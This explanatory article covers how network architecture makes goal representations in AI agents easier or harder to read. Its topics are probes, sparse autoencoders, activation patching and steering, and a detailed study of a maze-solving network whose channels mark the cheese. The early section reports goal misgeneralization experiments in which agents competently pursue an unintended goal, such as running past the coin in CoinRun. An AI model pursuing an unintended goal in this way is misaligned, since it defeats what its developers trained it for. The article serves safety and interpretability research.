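# How network architecture makes some goal representations easy to read and others opaque

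## What a goal representation is and how researchers test for one

A neural network agent, such as a game-playing program or a language model that carries out tasks, computes many intermediate numbers as it turns observations into actions. Some of these numbers carry information about the agent's goal. If editing them also changes what the agent does, they form a *goal representation*.

Goal representations are much easier to find in some networks than in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, and found small internal grids with a bright spot where the cheese was. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a similar task, moving to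 a goal square on a grid written out as text. They had to train a second, smaller network to recover the square's position from the model's internal numbers, and it did so only roughly. Much of this difference in readability comes from how the networks are built, though the two agents also differ in size and training.

### Why safety researchers want to read goals

An agent's good behaviour in training usually fits more than one goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train agents on the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of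 the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level, but mostly ignored the coin. The reward was correctly specified, since agents earned it only by collecting the coin, but running to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level.

Shah and colleagues make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent can learn an unintended goal even from a correct specification. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), contrast this with capability misgeneralization, where the agent acts incompetently in a new situation. Better planning tends to fix incompetence, but it helps an agent with the wrong goal achieve that goal more reliably.

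More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. But this fix requires guessing in advance which wrong goal a network might learn, which is hard. The answer depends partly on the network's *inductive bias*, its preference for some solutions over others because of how it is built, before it sees any data. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, matching colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the preferences of 108 maze agents with different training histories and found instead that shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different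 target, which bears on frontier language models because they too are trained in several stages.

Behavioural tests reveal such surprises only in situations that researchers think to test. Reading the goal from the network's internals could avoid this limit, provided the reading is accurate.

### What there is to read

A *policy network* takes in an observation and returns a probability for each available action. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the input. In a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, each layer arranges its activations in a stack of two-dimensional grids called *channels*. One channel might have high values wherever the image has a vertical edge.

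A transformer, the type behind current language models, works on a sequence of *tokens*: pieces of words, or in other applications chess squares or image patches. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which was 2,880 numbers long in the model that Arghal and colleagues used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how it changes at each layer as plain addition:

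new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer works from the sum of everything earlier layers have added. The vector is a list with no spatial layout.

A goal representation in either kind of network may encode several different things. For example, a hypothetical agent might have to fetch a red ball and then a blue one on an eight-by-eight grid. Its activations might encode the *target location* (column 6, row 2), the *target identity* (the red ball) or the *goal selection* (which of the two balls to fetch now). If someone moves the red ball, only the target location changes. Once the agent has picked up the red ball, the goal selection switches to the blue ball, although the blue ball's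 location and colour haven't changed.

A plan, unlike a goal, is a sequence of future moves, such as up, up, left. A new wall can change the plan without changing the goal. An agent heading for the ball and one heading for a door behind it could make the same three moves, so a researcher who has decoded those moves has not yet decoded the goal.

### Tools for reading

The simplest method is to draw the activations as a picture. In the invented agent, one channel might show 4.0 at column 6, row 2 and almost zero everywhere else. One picture is weak evidence that the channel tracks the ball, because the spot could be a response to anything on that square. The evidence is much stronger if the researcher moves the ball several times and the spot follows it each time.

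A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while keeping the network itself frozen. A *linear probe* predicts from a weighted sum of the activations. With two activations, *a* and *b*, it might learn to predict that the ball is on the left whenever 2*a* − *b* is above zero. A *nonlinear probe*, usually a small MLP, can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures. Suppose the ball is on the left exactly when one of *a* and *b* is high and the other is low. No linear probe can classify all four combinations of high and low correctly, but an MLP learns the rule easily.

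*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that when a probe can learn practically any function, a good score may come from the probe's own abilities instead of from the representation. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest adequate probe, along with a control task in which the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. A hypothetical probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones would reveal very little about the representation.

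Probes find only what someone has labels for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs none: it is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training objective, in the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, is to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation vector, ĥ the rewritten one, z the list of feature strengths, and λ the weight on keeping those strengths few and small. Say three activations in the ball-fetching agent read (3, 7, 4). The dictionary might contain the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and five times the one plus five times the other gives exactly those numbers. By looking at the inputs that excite each feature, a researcher might label them "ball to the left" and "wall ahead". The 7 in the middle mixes both, so nobody could have told ball from wall by looking at that activation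 alone. Such mixing is what one would expect under *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

The method has worked on at least one small agent, which had to learn by trial and error which bucket each shape belonged in. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features in that agent that matched task concepts and particular action strategies. The paper's strongest evidence is that the features matched what the agent did, but this does not establish that they caused its actions.

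### Tools for editing

To find out what drives an action, researchers intervene on a network's activations. *Activation patching* replaces some of them with activations from another input to see whether behaviour changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs of a language model. One run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris, and another completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but uses the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one token position. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers and positions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the technique's other names, and work on maze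 agents often calls it resampling.

To test a hypothetical agent that walks to a red ball on a grid, researchers could run it twice on the same grid, first with the ball in the top left corner and then with it in the bottom right, and copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the agent in the first run then walks to the empty bottom right corner, it was getting its target location from the copied activations.

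*Steering* changes behaviour without retraining by setting activations by hand or adding a vector to them. A common method is to average the activations over many runs in which the agent pursues the red ball, subtract the average over runs in which it pursues the blue one, and add some multiple of the difference while the agent is heading for the blue ball. If the agent turns and heads for the red ball instead, the vector influences goal selection. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and that it can disturb several features at once. Successful steering therefore shows that the vector can influence behaviour, but not whether the network ordinarily produces that behaviour in the same way.

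### Decoding and causal use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. For example, the ball's position could still be decodable long after the network has determined the agent's next move.

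Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image, and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode and what affected the network's answer. Each image patch has its own token, and an additional summary token feeds the final answer. In the last layers, a linear probe on the tokens of the shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe found only weak information about the count in the same tokens, but patching one of them from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. The count was decodable from the summary token from the middle layers on, but patching that token affected the answer only at the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is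 still carrying the count from the shapes to the summary token in the middle layers and has finished by the last ones.

The gap also appears inside a single probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a linear probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split what the probe reads into features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing sets of shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the set's size, while removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half,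 the difference shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

A failed edit is only weak evidence that a network doesn't use a representation, because networks often hold the same information in several places and may rely on the remaining copies when one is overwritten. When Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the positions where their probes had succeeded, the language model's moves did not change. What they decoded therefore remains a candidate goal representation until a more thorough edit shows whether the model uses it.

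### Grades of legibility

A goal representation is *legible* when people can read it by a stated method. Legibility has three grades, from easiest to hardest: readable by eye, readable by a linear probe, and readable only by a nonlinear probe. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is close to the linear grade, because the autoencoder computes each feature's strength from a weighted sum followed by a cutoff. Whether editing a representation changes behaviour should be reported separately from its legibility. In the counting network, for example, a linear probe could read the last-layer tokens, but editing them did not change behaviour.

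The grade also depends on how researchers label the property they probe for. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which discs flip between black and white, and then probed it for the state of each square. A nonlinear probe could tell black, white and empty squares apart with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. They showed that a linear probe was enough with these labels, and that adding simple vectors to the activations controlled the model's play.

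*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports new measurements on the original network. With black and white labels, the nonlinear probe reached 89% and the linear probe 74.5%. With the relative labels, both scored between 98% and 99%. The linear probe's 74.5% is worse than it looks, because knowing where players had placed discs and ignoring every flip would give a higher score. The network was the same for both sets of labels, so a finding that only a nonlinear probe can read some goal may reflect the choice of labels as much as the network.

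## Why convolution keeps a map and a transformer need not

Mini and colleagues could find the cheese by eye because every channel in the middle of their maze network is a small grid with the same layout as the maze. That layout comes from the way a convolutional layer computes its output, so training did not have to create it. A transformer does not start with such a layout, but its input format or its training can supply one.

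### Shifting the input shifts the output

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a *filter*, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form one channel. The invented filter used here has a weight of 2 at its centre, 1 in each of the four cells next to the centre, and 0 in the corners. The first pair of grids shows an input with one marked cell and the resulting channel. In the second pair, the mark is two columns further right.

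```
input        output          input        output
0 0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 1 0
0 1 0 0 0    1 2 1 0 0       0 0 0 1 0    0 0 1 2 1
0 0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
```

The output has the same shape both times, two columns apart. This property is *translation equivariance*: shifting the input and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive it in a few lines. Let f(x) be the input at position x and w(y) the filter's weight at offset y from its centre. The output is

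g(x) = Σ w(y) f(x + y), summed over all offsets y

If the input shifts by t, its value at x becomes f(x − t), and the output becomes

Σ w(y) f(x + y − t) = g(x − t)

This is the old output, shifted by t. The derivation works because w depends only on the offset y, not on the position x, so the layer uses the same weights everywhere. This is called *weight sharing*. A layer with separate weights for each position could learn to detect cheese in one corner of the maze and miss it everywhere else. The converse also holds, since *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that convolution is the only linear operation that is translation equivariant.

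Stacking convolutional layers preserves translation equivariance. Cohen and Welling show that it is also preserved by functions that act on each activation separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and by adding two equivariant grids. Convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because an upright filter responds differently to an image turned on its side.

*Geometric Deep Learning* distinguishes equivariance from *invariance*, where the output stays the same when the input shifts.

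*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains that image classifiers usually become invariant to position through a final step that pools over all positions. This works for detecting whether a picture contains a cat, but an agent walking to a piece of cheese needs the cheese's location.

The derivation applies to a shift of the whole input. When a researcher moves the cheese in a maze, the walls stay where they are, so the spot in a channel follows the cheese exactly only if the surrounding walls don't affect that channel.

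### The layers of the maze network

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design that the maze network uses. IMPALA is a system for training one agent on many tasks at once, and the larger of its two networks has 15 convolutional layers. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of the layers. The network has three blocks, each with one convolution, then max-pooling, then two residual blocks of two convolutions each. A residual block adds the result of its convolutions to its own input. After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list and passes it to a dense layer, in which every input connects to every output.

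Max-pooling takes the largest value in each small window. In IMPALA networks it has a *stride* of 2 (it produces an output only at every second position), so each block halves the width and height of the grid. The maze network's input is a 64×64-pixel image of a maze of up to 25×25 squares. The cheese-tracking channels are among the 128 channels after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, each of which is a 16×16 grid of activations.

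### What makes the map inexact

The IMPALA network in duo_ai, an open-source library, max-pools over 3×3 windows spaced two pixels apart. Along one row of pixels, numbered from 0, one window covers pixels 3 to 5 and the next covers 5 to 7. A single bright pixel at position 4 falls in one window and produces one bright output. At position 5 it falls in both windows and produces two adjacent bright outputs. At position 6 it produces one again, a step further along. A shift of two pixels therefore moves the output by one step, while a shift of one pixel changes its shape. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) traces the problem to skipping positions between windows, since taking the maximum at every position would preserve equivariance.

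After two such steps, the maze network is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 4 pixels in each direction. A maze square is about 2.6 pixels wide, so moving the cheese by one square sometimes moves the spot to the next cell of the grid and sometimes only changes its shape.

Larger strides do more damage to the map. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that moving an image by a single pixel could change a classifier's top answer with a probability of up to 30%. One of their networks reduced the image by a factor of 60, so they expected exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. They also explain that broad detectors cope better than sharp ones because the signal from a detector that responds only when an object is exactly centred can vanish when the object lands on a skipped position.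 The maze network's overlapping windows leave no gaps, and it reduces the image by only a factor of 4, so its map is coarse but usable.

Padding lets a convolutional network represent a place such as the top right corner even when nothing in the image marks it. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the filter fits at the border. If a 3×3 filter of ones passes over an image of ones, the output is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested this effect with a small network trained to output positions. Without padding, the network recovered almost no position information from images. It did better with one ring of zeros and better still with two.

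The map ends at the flattening step. For a 64×64 image, the convolutional layers of the standard IMPALA network produce 32 channels of 8×8, or 2,048 numbers, and the dense layer connects each number to each of its 256 outputs with a separate weight. Trumpp and colleagues count 83.76% of the network's parameters in this layer. Because it does not share weights between positions, the same object can have quite different effects in different places. When the researchers moved the characters in the game Bigfish across a fixed background, the agent's action probabilities changed substantially.

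They then averaged each final channel over all positions instead of flattening it. The actions became less sensitive to such shifts, and the largest version scored 17% higher on unseen levels across 16 games, with 35% fewer parameters. Averaging removes the grid, but *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that a network can still encode position in the pattern of values across channels, which averaging preserves. A researcher would then need a probe to read a location that was visible by eye a few layers earlier.

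### How much of the maze one activation can depend on

An activation's *receptive field*, the patch of input pixels that can affect it, is too large to explain why the bright spot appears at the cheese. Each 3-wide filter or pooling window widens the field by twice the distance, in pixels, between neighbouring positions in its input. That distance starts at 1 and doubles at every pooling step.

| Layer | Distance between inputs (pixels) | Width of field afterwards (pixels) |
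|---|---|---|
| Block 1, convolution | 1 | 3 |
| Block 1, max-pooling | 1 | 5 |
| Block 1, four residual convolutions | 2 | 9, 13, 17, 21 |
| Block 2, convolution | 2 | 25 |
| Block 2, max-pooling | 2 | 29 |
| Block 2, first two residual convolutions | 4 | 37, 45 |

The calculation assumes 3×3 filters, the size that *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) lists for this design. At the cheese-tracking channels, the receptive field is 45 pixels wide in a 64-pixel-wide image, which covers between 17 and 18 squares of a maze 25 squares across. By the first convolution of the third block, it is 69 pixels wide, wider than the image.

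An activation near the middle of the grid could thus respond to cheese eight squares away. Equivariance allows this because it requires the output to move with the cheese, but not to be in the same place. A filter whose only nonzero weight is off centre is still equivariant, though it always puts the activation one cell to the side of the cheese. So is a very broad filter, which spreads the activation over much of the grid.

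Two features of the design favour a compact spot in the right place. A residual block adds its output to its unchanged input, so a spot that forms early stays in the same cell of the same channel unless later layers cancel it. Pixels near the centre of the field also have more routes to the activation than pixels near its edge. With two successive 3-wide filters, the five pixels in the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With four, the central pixel has 19 routes and the outermost pixels have 1 each.

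The *effective receptive field*, the part that matters in practice, can therefore be much smaller than 45 pixels. If all weights were equal and pooling took averages, about 95% of the influence along each direction would come from within 12 pixels (about five maze squares) of the centre. Training can increase the influence of more distant pixels, so the architecture has an inductive bias towards nearby pixels but is not limited to them.

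### Attention ignores order unless something marks it

A self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token, using the same weights for every token. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key. A softmax function turns each token's scores into shares that add up to one, and the token's output is the sum of all the values, weighted by those shares. This calculation doesn't use the tokens' positions.

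*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the proof that order makes no difference. Let the rows of three matrices Q, K and V hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, and let P be a matrix that reorders rows. Reordering the tokens gives PQ, PK and PV. The table of shares, A, becomes PAPᵀ, which has the same entries with its rows and columns reordered. The output is then

PAPᵀ · PV = P · AV

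because PᵀP cancels out. Each token gets exactly the output it had before, in its new position. This is *permutation equivariance*. The MLPs treat each token separately, so, as *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) shows, the result extends layer by layer to the whole transformer.

Permutation equivariance is a much broader symmetry than convolution's shift equivariance, since a permutation can scatter neighbouring squares that a shift would keep together. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) describes the result as treating an image as a bag of pixels. Suppose a transformer receives a 5×5 maze as 25 tokens with no information about position: one for the mouse, one for the cheese and 23 for empty floor. The mouse's token gets the same vector wherever the cheese is, so an agent that chose its moves from that vector could not head towards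 the cheese.

Designers usually solve this by adding a position-specific vector to each token, or by making the attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Many language models also have a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with this mask is not permutation equivariant. For example, if the first token carries a unique signal and a layer attends equally to all available tokens, the second token receives half of the signal, the third a third, and so on. The signal's strength then encodes the token's position.

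A language model gets a position in the text this way, which is not the same as a place in the maze. If someone writes out a 5×5 maze row by row, with one token per square and one per line break, the square to the right is one token later and the square below is six tokens later. In a maze seven squares wide, the square below is eight tokens later. The model has to learn how the text relates to the two-dimensional layout, whereas a convolutional network starts with that layout.

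A transformer can therefore preserve location in two ways. When each token stands for a place, such as a chess square, a researcher can read each token's vector separately and arrange the results on a board. The vector may still describe something other than its own square, since attention can bring in information from any distance in a single layer, while a 3×3 convolution reaches only one cell further. When the tokens don't stand for places, the values in the vectors have to encode the location.

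### Which directions inside a vector are special

Nothing about the design of a transformer's residual stream makes its 700th number a better place to look for a goal than some mixture of all its numbers. To see this, take a vector x in the residual stream and a layer that reads it by multiplying it by weights W. Now rotate every vector in the stream with the same rotation matrix R, and replace W with WRᵀ. The layer then computes

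WRᵀ · Rx = Wx

which is what it computed before. Rotating the weights with which each layer writes to the stream keeps the additions consistent too. The altered network gives the same outputs for every input, although nearly every number in its residual stream has changed.

For example, suppose the vector (3, 0) means "goal to the left, strength 3", and a later layer reads it with the weights (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the vector into roughly (2.1, 2.1) and the weights into roughly (0.7, 0.7), but their dot product is still 3. Someone looking at individual numbers would now find the goal spread over both. A linear probe works equally well before and after the rotation because it learns its own weighted sum. Researchers who study transformers therefore often need probes to find what they could see by eye in a convolutional network.

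Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. Transformers rescale the vector before each layer uses it. Dividing the vector by its length is compatible with any rotation, but some versions also subtract the average of its entries, and then the argument works only for rotations that preserve that average. Those rotations still give a vast number of equivalent ways to write the same information.

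ReLU breaks the symmetry because it acts on each number separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, no simple change to the weights can undo the rotation. Researchers call such axes *privileged* because the computation treats them differently from other directions. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs have privileged axes, but whether any one of them has a single meaning has to be measured.

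In the maze network, the channels are privileged even along the residual path, because each residual block starts by applying ReLU directly to the running sum and max-pooling takes the maximum of each channel separately. In a transformer, a weight matrix sits between the residual stream and the nonlinearity, and it can be adjusted to cancel a rotation of the stream.

The grid and the channels help a researcher in independent ways. If someone replaced a cheese channel and a wall channel with two different mixtures of them, each new channel would show both cheese and walls and would be harder to label, but the cheese would still appear in the right place.

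### Where, but not which or why

Given these properties, when a convolutional agent's target is a visible object, the target's location should often appear as a spot on a grid, and the spot should move when the object moves. In a recurrent network built from convolutions, the same grid can carry over from one time step to the next, so planned moves can also be represented at locations on it.

Training determines what each channel detects, and convolution does not guarantee that any channel will respond to cheese alone. A filter could respond to everything yellow, or to both the cheese and the mouse, and still be equivariant.

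The architecture does even less to make the choice of goal easy to read. If a maze contains a red ball and a blue ball, the grid can show both, whichever one the agent is fetching. The choice between them might appear as a brighter spot on one ball, or it might be in a channel that looks like noise. We also can't tell from the grid why the network tracks an object, because a spot that marks something to avoid would move in the same way as one that marks a target.

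## The maze network whose channels mark the cheese

Convolution gave the maze network map-like grids of activations, and training led some of them to mark the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested whether the mouse's moves depend on those grids, first by copying activations from one maze to another and then by setting values themselves. Their edits often redirected the mouse, but it is less clear whether they changed the network's goal or only its representation of where the target was.

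### Cheese in one corner of the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained the network on a maze game from Procgen, a set of arcade-like games that generate new levels automatically. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a maze, which ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. At each step the network moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

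The network uses the 15-layer IMPALA design and has 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues left out the design's recurrent part, so the network has no memory. At every step it receives a picture of the whole maze and computes the next move from that picture alone. Any information it uses about the cheese's location must therefore be in the activations it computes from that picture. They trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, using proximal policy optimization. This reinforcement learning method makes actions with better-than-expected results more likely while limiting the size of each change.

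In the first version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more networks, each with the cheese placed at random within a successively larger square region in that corner. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but the networks kept using position as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

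Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with a 5×5 training region, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top right corner in others. They looked at mazes with a *decision square*, the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In 5,239 such mazes, all with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The network had thus learned to head for cheese beyond that region, though not reliably, so it was reasonable to look for a representation of the cheese's location that works across the whole maze.

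### Eleven channels out of 128

The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and looked at which activations changed. In a layer about halfway through the network, one researcher noticed channel 55, whose activations were around 0.6 at the cheese's position and mostly around −0.2 elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese slightly but consistently across dozens of mazes, and the researchers saw no other effect on the mouse's behaviour.

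They then looked through all 128 channels at that layer while moving the cheese. In eleven of them, including channel 55, a bright spot followed the cheese.

This search could find only channels that a person can read by eye, so the network may also use others, such as channels that combine information about the cheese and the walls.

Some of the eleven channels also differ in their effects. Writing a high value into channel 88 moved the mouse in much the same way as writing one into channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

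### Copying activations from other mazes

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make the mouse behave as though the cheese were where it is in that other maze. The mouse's behavior should therefore stay the same if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different.

Mini and colleagues measured how often the swap changed the network's most likely action at the decision square in 200 mazes. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference supports the hypothesis, but the channels also carry some other information that affects behaviour, since the swap sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place.

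The 40% is more impressive than it looks, because even a perfect set of cheese channels would not have reached 100%. Two cheese locations beyond the same branch of a fork require the same move. In other mazes the mouse was heading for the corner anyway, so the location of the cheese may have made no difference. The effect also depended on the new location. The mouse went to the top right corner when the copied activations came from a maze with cheese near there, but it usually still went to the top right when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right corner.

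In a smaller test on 30 mazes, the researchers added a control in which they swapped eleven randomly chosen channels. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of the maze.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

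The cheese's location in the second maze mattered for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts, but made little difference for the other channels. All the numbers are small, partly because they include many squares in corridors where there is only one sensible way to go.

Under the hypothesis, swapping the cheese channels should have had almost no effect when the cheese was in the same place, but it changed behaviour more than swapping the other channels did. The researchers suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the action, which would inflate both numbers in the first row. They also point out that an average cannot distinguish many trivial changes from a few large ones at important squares. The fork test is better evidence because it covers only a square where the choice matters.

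### Moving the mouse with one activation

The 128 channels at this layer hold 32,768 activations in total. To send the mouse to a particular square, the researchers changed only one of them, setting the corresponding cell of channel 55 to +5.5 at every step. In many mazes, the mouse then walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. The targeting is slightly imprecise because 16 cells have to cover 25 squares in each direction.

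The value +5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in this channel, and the researchers chose it by trying different strengths on one maze. The edit therefore shows that later layers respond to a strong spot in channel 55 by moving the mouse towards it. It is weaker evidence about how much the spot produced by real cheese affects the mouse's movement.

In a variant, they set the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well and slightly reduced its attraction to the real cheese. The channel's irregular pattern of negative values, which nobody has been able to interpret, therefore seems to matter little.

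To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used the *normalized path probability*. For a target n steps away, with p₁ the probability that the network assigns to the correct first move, p₂ to the correct second move and so on, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a square is three moves away and the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the correct moves. Their product is 0.216, and its cube root is 0.6. Taking the root makes nearby and distant squares comparable, since the plain product shrinks with every extra step.

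The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes so that it would not interfere with the edit, and targeted every open square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they instead set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

These averages describe the probability of individual moves, not how often the mouse reaches the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, so a small gain in the average can double the chance of a direct walk. The measure also doesn't count runs in which the mouse pauses or takes a wrong turn and still arrives.

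Editing all eleven channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the single edit was much stronger. This suggests that the later layers combine information from several channels, and that a stronger signal in one only partly makes up for a missing signal in the others.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. That is likely, given how they found the eleven, but some of the gap could simply be due to how the edit was made. It writes the same number into a single cell of each channel, whereas real cheese produces a spot with a particular shape and a different strength in each. Copying all eleven channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square would remove this difference. If real cheese still worked better,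 the remaining gap would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

The edits raised the path probability at every distance from the route between the mouse's start and the top right corner, but it remained lower for targets further from that route. Similarly, the unedited network often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so an artificial spot seems to have the same limits as the behaviour it triggers.

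### Subtracting the cheese

The channel edits relied on somebody recognizing the cheese in a picture. The researchers had already found another way to change the mouse's behaviour that required no such inspection. They recorded all 32,768 activations at the same layer twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times. The difference is the *cheese vector*:

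cheese vector = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

Here A stands for the activations at that layer. At every later step in the same maze, the researchers changed the activations to

new activations = old activations + α × cheese vector

where α is −1 to subtract the vector and +1 to add it.

Subtracting the vector must work at the starting square, because it gives exactly the activations the network would have had without cheese. The result is uncertain everywhere else, because the activations change as the mouse moves but the vector is still the one from the start.

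Subtracting the cheese vector worked at the other squares too. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect of subtraction did not come merely from disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector, however, had almost no effect.

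The researchers first guessed that the vector represented a general drive to get cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. They then considered that subtracting the vector might erase the signs of cheese from one part of the network's map, while adding it would only confirm that there is cheese where the network has already detected some.

If this second explanation is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. This was roughly true in practice, as a vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in a maze with different walls, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The architecture explains this, because an activation at this layer can depend only on a patch of the image 45 pixels wide. The cheese vector is therefore zero except in an area about eleven cells across,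 centred on the cheese, and subtracting it leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

The explanation is incomplete. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few others it didn't.

Doubling the cheese signal by adding the vector did nothing, while a spot nine times stronger than normal in channel 55 moved the mouse. Adding the vector strengthens a signal that is already present across all the network's channels. The spot appears where no other channel shows any cheese, so it may have to be stronger to compensate. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

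The cheese vector led to work with language models. The team guessed that the same subtraction could capture much broader properties. For example, one could run a language model on a prompt that invites a kind reply and on another that invites an unkind one, then add the difference in activations to later runs. After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, one member of the team put the chance that such edits could quickly change a language model's values at 60%, though many of his colleagues doubted the idea. Later in 2023, several members of the team published a method for steering language models with such differences. Mini and colleagues cite work from 2022 that had already added vectors to a language model.

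### Belief or motivation

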